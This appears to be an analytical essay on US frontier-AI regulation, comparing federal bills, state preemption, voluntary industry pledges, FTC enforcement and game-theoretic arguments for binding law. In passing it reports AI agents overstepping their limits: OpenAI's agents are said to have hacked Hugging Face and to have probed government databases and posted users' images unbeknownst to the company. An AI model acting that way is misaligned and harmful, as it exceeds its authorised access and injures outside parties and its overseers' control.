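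LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has a related concern about the government acting without a proper statute. In a commentary, it objects to the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the affected company, and urges Congress to legislate soon. A company facing a formal licensing decision can at least ask for written reasons and appeal, but it may be able to do neither if an official only phones to suggest a delay.

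### Who could stop a model

The main federal proposals all require some disclosure or testing. They differ more sharply over who could stop a dangerous model and when.

Under Anthropic's own proposal, a judge would make that decision. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft bill, which the company has privately shared with members of Congress. Developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. Anthropic based the draft on a policy framework that covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

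Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The court requirement would protect developers subject to the law, including Anthropic, from arbitrary decisions by officials. It would also require officials to persuade a judge before acting on a danger that might be hours away.

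The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without going to court first. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. It is often described as a disclosure and audit bill, and most of its pages concern those subjects.

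The bill sorts developers into three tiers, with more duties at each:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; notice of a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; an annual independent audit; registration |
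| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with reports at least every six months |

The second and third tiers involve different kinds of inspection. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a filter will block questions about growing dangerous viruses. The annual auditor would check that the company runs the filter. The verification organisation would assess whether a filter is enough protection. The White House accord of September 2026 calls only for the kind of check the auditor would do.

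The bill also tries to keep both kinds of inspector independent. An auditor and a developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. A verification organisation would need a government licence, would see unredacted records, and would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. But it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. This immunity might persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but it would also remove one reason to do it well. The government could still revoke the organisation's licence.

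Under the standard these organisations would apply, a developer has done enough when its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster could pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion. Nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the expected loss, so two competent organisations might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

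A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to run all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the official's tasks, which include writing rules for frameworks, licensing the verification organisations and reviewing developers' incident reports. The bill creates the post in a single definition and gives its holder 180 days to write three sets of regulations. An office without enough specialists would probably accept whatever the developers and their assessors told it.

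If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if there was no time for it. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, but until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison.

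The same part of the bill would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would address part of LawAI's complaint about improvised powers, but officials could still apply pressure on other grounds.

The American AI Security Act would go furthest of these three because the government would examine every covered model before release, even if no one suspected an emergency. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They would have to do so again after substantially modifying a model. The agency would look for capabilities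 that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline. This is close to a licence with automatic approval after at most two months. It would protect companies from a slow bureaucracy, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can't replace the government's review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

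According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

### What would happen to the state laws

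Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. Companies want it to do so because they dislike following many different rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a panel in December that differing state requirements could especially burden small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws exempt small businesses from most of their duties, so his argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

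The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, the president ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace them.

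The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft in June, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override all three state frontier laws. The July bill that went to the U.S. House of Representatives dropped the three-year limit and has no expiry date, although a Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, was still criticising the limit in December. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk.

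A court might have to decide whether "new" exempts laws that states passed before the Act. The clause is almost certainly meant to cover them, since the summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. States could still protect children, regulate those who deploy AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection.

This division matters in the case of the patient who stayed at home with chest pain. The federal bill would require reports only of model thefts, losses of control, certain kinds of deception and catastrophic harm, so it would not require a report of his death. A state could require the hospital to report it, but a state law requiring the developer to do so might be invalid, because the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without setting a minimum number of victims.

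Trahan has since proposed to reverse the approach. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones, so a stricter New York rule on incident reports would remain in force. But somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and that could be hard if, say, a state required faster reports and the federal law required more detailed ones.

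Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same three areas as the July bill. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act does not mention overriding state laws. If that act became law on its own, a developer might have to submit a model to the NSA and also meet California's and New York's requirements.

### After the midterm elections

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative record, showed that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by early September. The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. No member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to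 reintroduce them.

They will do so in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. That version would expand incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November.

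Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will join the House in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines. The firm sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass the bill. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be hard to reconcile with a federal law that left every stricter state law in place.

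## The case for voluntary commitments

President Trump wants AI companies to police themselves while prosecutors and regulators enforce existing laws. On the day six companies signed the September accord, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A week earlier, he had written that the Department of Justice and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to", as The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports.

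Voluntary commitments have other defenders. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed it for Meta, described it as "a start". Academic lawyers such as Gary Marchant study pledges as a form of "soft law", meaning rules that set expectations but that no government can directly enforce. Between them, people who favour pledges rely on five main arguments:

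| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI changes within months. A statute can take years to pass or amend, but a company can revise a pledge in weeks. | Pledges keep up with the technology better than laws do. |
| Knowledge | Good safeguards depend on detailed knowledge of the systems. Developers have more of it than regulators. | Developers should design the safeguards. |
| Borders | AI's dangers cross borders. Governments often fail to agree on treaties, but companies from rival countries can sign the same pledge. | Pledges can apply where no treaty does. |
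| Trial | Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. A law tends to fix whatever test is in use when it passes. | Companies should try out practices before a law requires them. |
| Competition | Compliance has high fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. | Heavy regulation protects the largest companies from rivals. |

None of these arguments shows that companies will keep their pledges. They are also stronger against detailed or premature laws than against all laws.

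### Speed and knowledge

Technology changes faster than legislation, a gap Marchant calls the "pacing problem". Suppose a company promises in January to give each new model forty hacking exercises before release. By June its latest model solves all forty, so they can no longer show how dangerous the model is. The company can write harder exercises that week. If a statute had named the original forty, every developer would have to keep running a useless test until legislators amended the statute. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard "could quickly become obsolete", and Londono likewise values the accord's flexibility.

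But the freedom to revise a promise also weakens it, as with the Seoul thresholds. The harder exercises might show in June that the model is too dangerous to release, just as a competitor is about to launch. The company could then drop the exercises as easily as it could improve them. A law also doesn't have to name the forty exercises. Legislators can require adequate tests and let someone else update the details, as they did with the EU's code of practice and New York's new office. So speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to have no statute.

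Developers do know more about their systems than officials, which is the basis of the argument from knowledge. A developer can inspect the training data, internal logs and failed versions, whereas an official may see only the finished product. However, the National Law Review uses this advantage to argue for independent audits. If outsiders know little about a system, they have more reason to want someone other than management to check it.

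Developers can also be unaware of what their own systems are doing. According to the newsletter AI Central, which is hostile to the large laboratories, OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases and posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. Companies also don't always share what they know promptly. Anthropic and OpenAI were sometimes late to notify others of safety incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

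### Borders and trials

Companies can sign voluntary commitments even when their governments don't join a related international agreement, as happened at the Seoul summit. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. China's government did not join them, but a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, signed the companies' pledge alongside its American competitors. Freshfields considers this particularly significant because China and the US regulate technology so differently.

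A treaty looks unlikely for now, partly because the Trump administration rejects global oversight of AI. That leaves more room for pledges between companies. But Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told countries not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic", so the administration's position only partly supports this argument.

International pledges can also stall. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed in Seoul. In November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent tests of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the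 American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It is also unclear who would enforce the promises.

Governments could instead set conditions for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI companies that pass compulsory tests and independent audits. A Chinese developer that wanted customers in Japan would have to comply even if China had signed no international agreement. The EU already applies its AI Act to American companies in a similar way. The participating countries would still have to agree on the tests, but they wouldn't need the consent of the US or China.

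The argument for trials is probably the best of the five, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer. Suppose one company hires accountants to check its paperwork, a second hires hackers to attack its filters, and a third lets outside evaluators work beside its staff for a year. Officials could wait to see who finds the most serious problems and then require that method. If Congress required paperwork checks at the outset, the whole industry might spend a decade on them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in ways to make models safer.

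Officials can learn from such a trial, though, only if someone records the results and sets a date to review them, and the accord provides for neither. All three companies in the example could keep their auditors' findings private, and officials would never learn which method worked. The trial could also go on indefinitely, since the accord commits nobody to seek legislation. This argument would be much stronger for a pledge that included published results and a review date.

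### Who pays and who writes the rules

The Trump administration often talks about compliance costs. Kratsios said in New Delhi that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he was also suspicious of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit AI development.

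If audits, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year, they take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The smaller company might sell itself to the larger one or never start.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do.

Pledges can favour large companies too. AI Central accuses the signatories of the September accord of writing their own future rules. The accord's four layers of control resemble what the big laboratories already have, and the Associated Press also reports that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the signatories could comply at once. Smaller competitors, and developers that publish their model weights for anyone to use, might have to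 build audit teams and board committees from scratch.

AI Central also treats the laboratories' earlier calls for binding oversight as part of the same strategy. It is hard to imagine evidence against this view, since it counts both asking for a strict law and signing a weak pledge as signs of that strategy. But the danger doesn't depend on the companies' motives. A legislator in a hurry may well copy an existing text, and the accord's suits the companies that signed it. Anyone who worries that laws will protect incumbents should also worry about pledges that could become laws.

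### How a broken promise can lead to a legal case

In the United States, a pledge can acquire some legal force without a new statute, because the FTC Act already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* applies this prohibition to the White House pledges of 2023, which senior people from seven companies affirmed in public. It argues that the FTC could challenge those statements if they proved false or misleading to consumers, and that the states have nearly identical powers. Londono also suggests that the FTC could punish broken promises under the 2026 accord.

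Suppose a developer's website says that an independent laboratory tests every model for hacking ability before release. The developer then releases a model that no laboratory has tested. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the legal standard, under which the FTC would have to show three things:

1. The developer made a representation to consumers, left out something important or engaged in a misleading practice. The sentence on the website is a clear representation.
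2. It was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC would need evidence that the test never took place, such as the developer's contracts and emails with the laboratory. It would not have to find a customer who had actually believed the claim.
3. It was material, which means that it was likely to affect what consumers chose to do. This would be easier to show for a hospital that bought the model because of its tests than for a teenager who used it for homework.

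The September accord would make a weaker case. It says that a company "should" partner with an independent auditor, which is an opinion about good practice. It doesn't tell a reasonable consumer whether Meta or xAI has an auditor, so the sentence isn't false if one of them has none. The FTC's lawyers would probably rely on the closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* quotes a line about building "trust with customers and the public", which the lawyers could also cite to show that the signatories were addressing consumers as well as the president. But the accord sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor could reply that it still intended to find one. The FTC would have a much better case if the company had advertised that it already followed the accord.

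The same law gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we test every model" in a draft will suggest "we aim to test our models" instead, and a company can avoid breaking a promise by making none. A company could also openly withdraw a promise before it stopped keeping it, as under California's SB 53.

The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company made no promise. It has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Skipping a test might not count as unfair if it led to no harm.

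FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). For a first deception, though, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company and can seek penalties only if the company violates it. By then, the untested model may have been on the market for years.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC began looking into AI developers before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord. The investigation concerns unfair and deceptive practices across the industry. Infobae reports that it also covers METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse incidents.

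On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) broke the news for Axios in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material could matter most to a deception case because it contains what the companies told their customers.

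The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The news came out the same day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In that filing, the company warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

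So far, the inquiry has forced companies to hand over evidence but has not established that anyone broke a promise. Its outcome may not depend on promises at all. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone. That liability would apply whether or not the developer had signed a pledge.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, agrees with the Trump administration that existing laws apply to AI. But in an interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she calls the accord "laughably toothless" and doubts that the FTC will seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. The FTC's membership gives her doubt some support. Only two of its five seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse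 à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a Reuters report from December. Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which gave the White House more control over the agency.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases without the FTC. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT harms minors, so the suit doesn't test whether a safety pledge is enforceable. More such suits may follow, since Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues.

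## The case for binding requirements

Developers may race to release new models even if they would all rather slow down. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. This is the main theoretical argument for laws over pledges, and a simple two-player game shows how it works.

### Two developers and a fine

Developers A and B are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and spend three more months testing it, or be fast and release it now. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

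| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too but 4 by being fast, since it can win customers while B is still testing. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A therefore gets one more point by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both will be fast and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

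If the two companies promised each other to be careful, each would still gain a point by breaking the promise unless there were a penalty. Any expected penalty above 1 point removes that incentive. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, a fast company would score 2.5 against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful, and 0.5 against a fast rival, compared with 1 for being careful. Both companies would then choose to be careful, and neither would be penalized.

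The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one fast developer in four, the fine has to exceed 4 points, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. Legislators can therefore make up for weak inspections with heavier fines, or the reverse.

If a point is worth $100 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a fine must exceed $400 million to deter a violation. The AI Act's maximum of $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be enough, but California's $1 million per violation would be far too small.

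Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, makes a similar argument about real companies in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that whether developers will slow down, as opposed to whether they should, depends on whether safety failures cost them more than racing does. He also cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing that much has a strong reason to put its money into whatever brings in customers soonest.

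### What the game leaves out

The game leaves out some factors that favour pledges. Customers may prefer a developer they trust, which would make care more profitable than it is in the table. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at a Washington think tank and used to work on AI policy at Google, calls this the companies' biggest incentive. Developers sometimes choose care without a law, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it held back a model over safety concerns.

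Real developers also release models repeatedly. Suppose B stays careful as long as A does, but switches to speed permanently once A is fast. If A is fast now, it gains one point on this release but gets 2 points instead of 3 on every later one. If A values each release at least half as much as the one before it, A does at least as well by being careful. But this requires B to be able to see what A did, and a company that expects to win the whole market with its next model has little reason to worry about later releases.

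The game omits other problems that complicate the case for law. Legislators have to define care, and a bad definition could reward developers for paperwork. The game also has no third developer in a country where the law does not apply. Finally, it assumes that two careful developers always do better than two fast ones, which may be false if the risk is small.

### A model in which pledges do better

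*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts from the last of these assumptions and defends pledges with a more detailed game, in which teams race to build a product that will dominate a market. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. But a team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Teams tend to copy whoever has done best.

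The right policy depends on two numbers: the chance of disaster, and the speed *s* of a reckless team compared with a careful one. The paper's main examples set *s* at 1.5, which gives three zones:

| Chance of disaster | What is best for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
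| Between the two limits | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Only the middle zone needs a regulator. A regulator that knew how risky a technology was could punish recklessness in that zone and leave the other teams alone. But people often learn how dangerous a technology is only after many of them have used it, so a regulator that punished all risk-taking could suppress useful work in the low-risk zone.

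The paper's alternative lets two teams agree before the race to take precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both join. A sanction can then slow down a team that joins and cheats. The sanction may come from the other team, which also loses some speed by imposing it, or from an outside institution such as the EU. Teams that refuse to join face no sanction, however reckless they are.

When teams punish cheating themselves, each follows one of five strategies. It can join the agreement and keep its word, join and cheat, refuse and take risks openly, or refuse but take precautions anyway. The fifth strategy is to act as an enforcer, which joins, keeps its word and punishes teams that cheat, but skips precautions whenever the other team won't join.

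In the low-risk zone, teams that openly take risks come to dominate, so the pledge does not suppress useful work. In the lower part of the middle zone, enforcers dominate. They become reckless too when a rival refuses to join, so refusing brings no advantage, and they slow down teams that join and then cheat. At high risk, teams take precautions with or without a pledge. Institutional sanctions for broken pledges produce similar results. Pledges therefore do as well as blanket punishment at high risk and can do better elsewhere. In the low-risk zone, they help most when punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, because blanket punishment would then suppress useful work. In the middle zone, they help most when punishing a rival does the punisher a lot of harm.

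However, teams in the model choose whether to make these pledges but are bound by them once they do. The model also assumes that the other team can tell who cheated, and cheating can persist if punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce the pledges. The White House accord contains no sanction, and a company loses nothing by refusing to sign. The model therefore gives a reason not to punish all risk-taking, but it supports the view that a pledge needs a penalty for breaking it.

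The model also understates the harm of recklessness by leaving out everyone except the teams. With a 30% chance of disaster, two reckless teams win prizes at 1.05 times the rate of two careful ones, because they are 1.5 times as fast and keep their winnings 70% of the time. Recklessness is therefore better for the teams as a group, but if each disaster also did modest damage to other people, the 5% gain would disappear.

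### People who signed nothing

Harm to outsiders is a separate argument for law. A hospital can refuse to buy a model or demand better terms, but its patients have no say in the contract. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a party to any pledge by OpenAI. Legislators, unlike a developer's customers, are supposed to represent everyone the product might hurt.

Victims can already sue in some cases. A legal nonprofit in California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. The threat of damages therefore works fairly well as a deterrent against ordinary accidents but poorly against the catastrophes that most frontier safety laws address.

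The journalist Sanger (2026) compares AI with other dangerous industries. Drug companies can't approve their own drugs, and Boeing can't certify its own planes. AI companies need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models they build with it. The comparison shows that self-regulation is unusual for such a powerful product, but it gives less guidance on what should replace it. A drug regulator can check whether patients in a trial recovered, but AI testers have no equally settled way to measure whether a model will escape control.

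A company can also withdraw its own promise, as the Seoul text allows. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and so issued an executive order. President Trump revoked it after taking office. An order that the next president can cancel has much the same weakness as a pledge, so Buchanan's account supports a statute more than another order.

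Some companies never sign voluntary commitments. Besides Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Hindustan Times lists the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir among the guests who left without signing the September accord. In the two-developer game, a signatory that keeps its pledge against a fast outsider gets 1 while the outsider gets 4, so the signatory would soon be tempted to drop the pledge. A national law can cover every developer in the country, but the same problem then arises between countries. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. In his view, the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions, or "throttling", to get a deal that binds both countries.

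### Four tests for the White House accord

Before he wrote about AI, Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can impose conditions on a foreign investment that threatens national security. By law, these conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. They must reduce the danger, someone must be able to check that the company has met them and keep monitoring it afterwards, and the government must be able to act on a breach.

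If a foreign company bought a business that held Americans' medical records, for example, an agreement might require it to keep the records on American servers, admit an inspector every three months and pay a penalty for any transfer abroad. Martin finds promising ideas in the September accord but thinks that it leaves the work of meeting the four tests to others. Its clauses do not all fail in the same way:

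| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous capabilities and hacking | Possibly, but each company decides what counts as "robust" | Only with access to the company's systems | Mostly by the company itself | No penalty |
| Internal team to check the controls | If it can overrule the people who want to release a model | Its existence, yes; its influence, hardly | Only from inside | No penalty |
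| Independent auditor or evaluator | Depends on access and the scope of the work | The contract, yes; the findings, only if someone releases them | No required frequency | No penalty |
| Independent board committee | Depends on what it does about bad news | Membership, fairly easily | It receives reports, but outsiders may not | No penalty |
| Regular meetings on standards | Only if companies adopt the standards | Yes, if companies announce the meetings | Partly; "regularly" sets no interval | No penalty |

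The first column is the most favourable to the accord. A good auditor could well find a broken filter before criminals do. But the lawyer Luiza Jarovsky points out in *Nautilus* that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Tom Wheeler (2026) likewise objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can set the scope of their own oversight.

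The auditor clause is weaker than some accounts suggest. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) provides only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Sanger, however, writes that the companies committed to embed outside experts in their development process, and Mehta describes an evaluator inside each company. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators separately.

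The last column needs a qualification, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception. Londono thinks this gives the government "enough teeth", but Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike the words "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that statements using them are false.

A clause that passed all four tests could still be short, though a company might consider it more carefully before signing. It might require each company to give a government-approved auditor full access by 1 March every year. The auditor would try to defeat the company's safeguards and would send the results to the Department of Commerce within 30 days. The company would pay $5 million for each day it was late or left a serious fault unrepaired.

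### Disclosure, audits, approval or a halt

Supporters of binding law agree that a company should not be free to ignore its safety duties but disagree about what those duties should be. If a developer's tests suggested that its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a disclosure law would require the developer to report the finding, and an audit law would let an outsider check it. A prior approval system would bar the developer from releasing the model until officials agreed. If Congress had halted frontier development, the developer would not have trained the model at all.

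People who support little regulation beyond disclosure tend to fear bad regulation as well as dangerous AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government and the public to see more of how companies use AI to automate AI research. They also want officials to prepare for a slowdown that may prove necessary, though they aren't certain it would do more good than harm. They therefore favour measures that would have few downsides even if the danger never appeared, and they reject any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. This approach is reasonable if there will be time to act on what companies disclose, but it is riskier if a single release could do irreversible damage.

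Advocates of audits don't trust developers to describe themselves accurately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, says in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Audits also leave the company in charge of its product, which appeals to people who distrust licences. Londono says an audit could help a court tell recklessness from an accident. He is defending voluntary audits, but compulsory ones would produce the same evidence from unwilling companies.

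Under both approaches, a developer can report a danger accurately, pass its audit and still release the model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. Prior approval would require officials to decide whether a model is acceptable before its release, and could place the burden of proof on the developer. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), people in Washington spent weeks discussing an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves drugs, before Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licences. The American AI Security Act would revive part of the idea. People who favour prior approval but nothing stricter assume that officials can tell acceptable models from dangerous ones, and that the acceptable ones are worth having.

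People who want a halt doubt the first assumption. Senator Bernie Sanders, who would permanently ban superintelligence, says it is "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, which is an argument for a temporary halt rather than a permanent ban. A temporary halt or a permanent ban would delay useful models, and a halt in one country would do little to stop developers in another.

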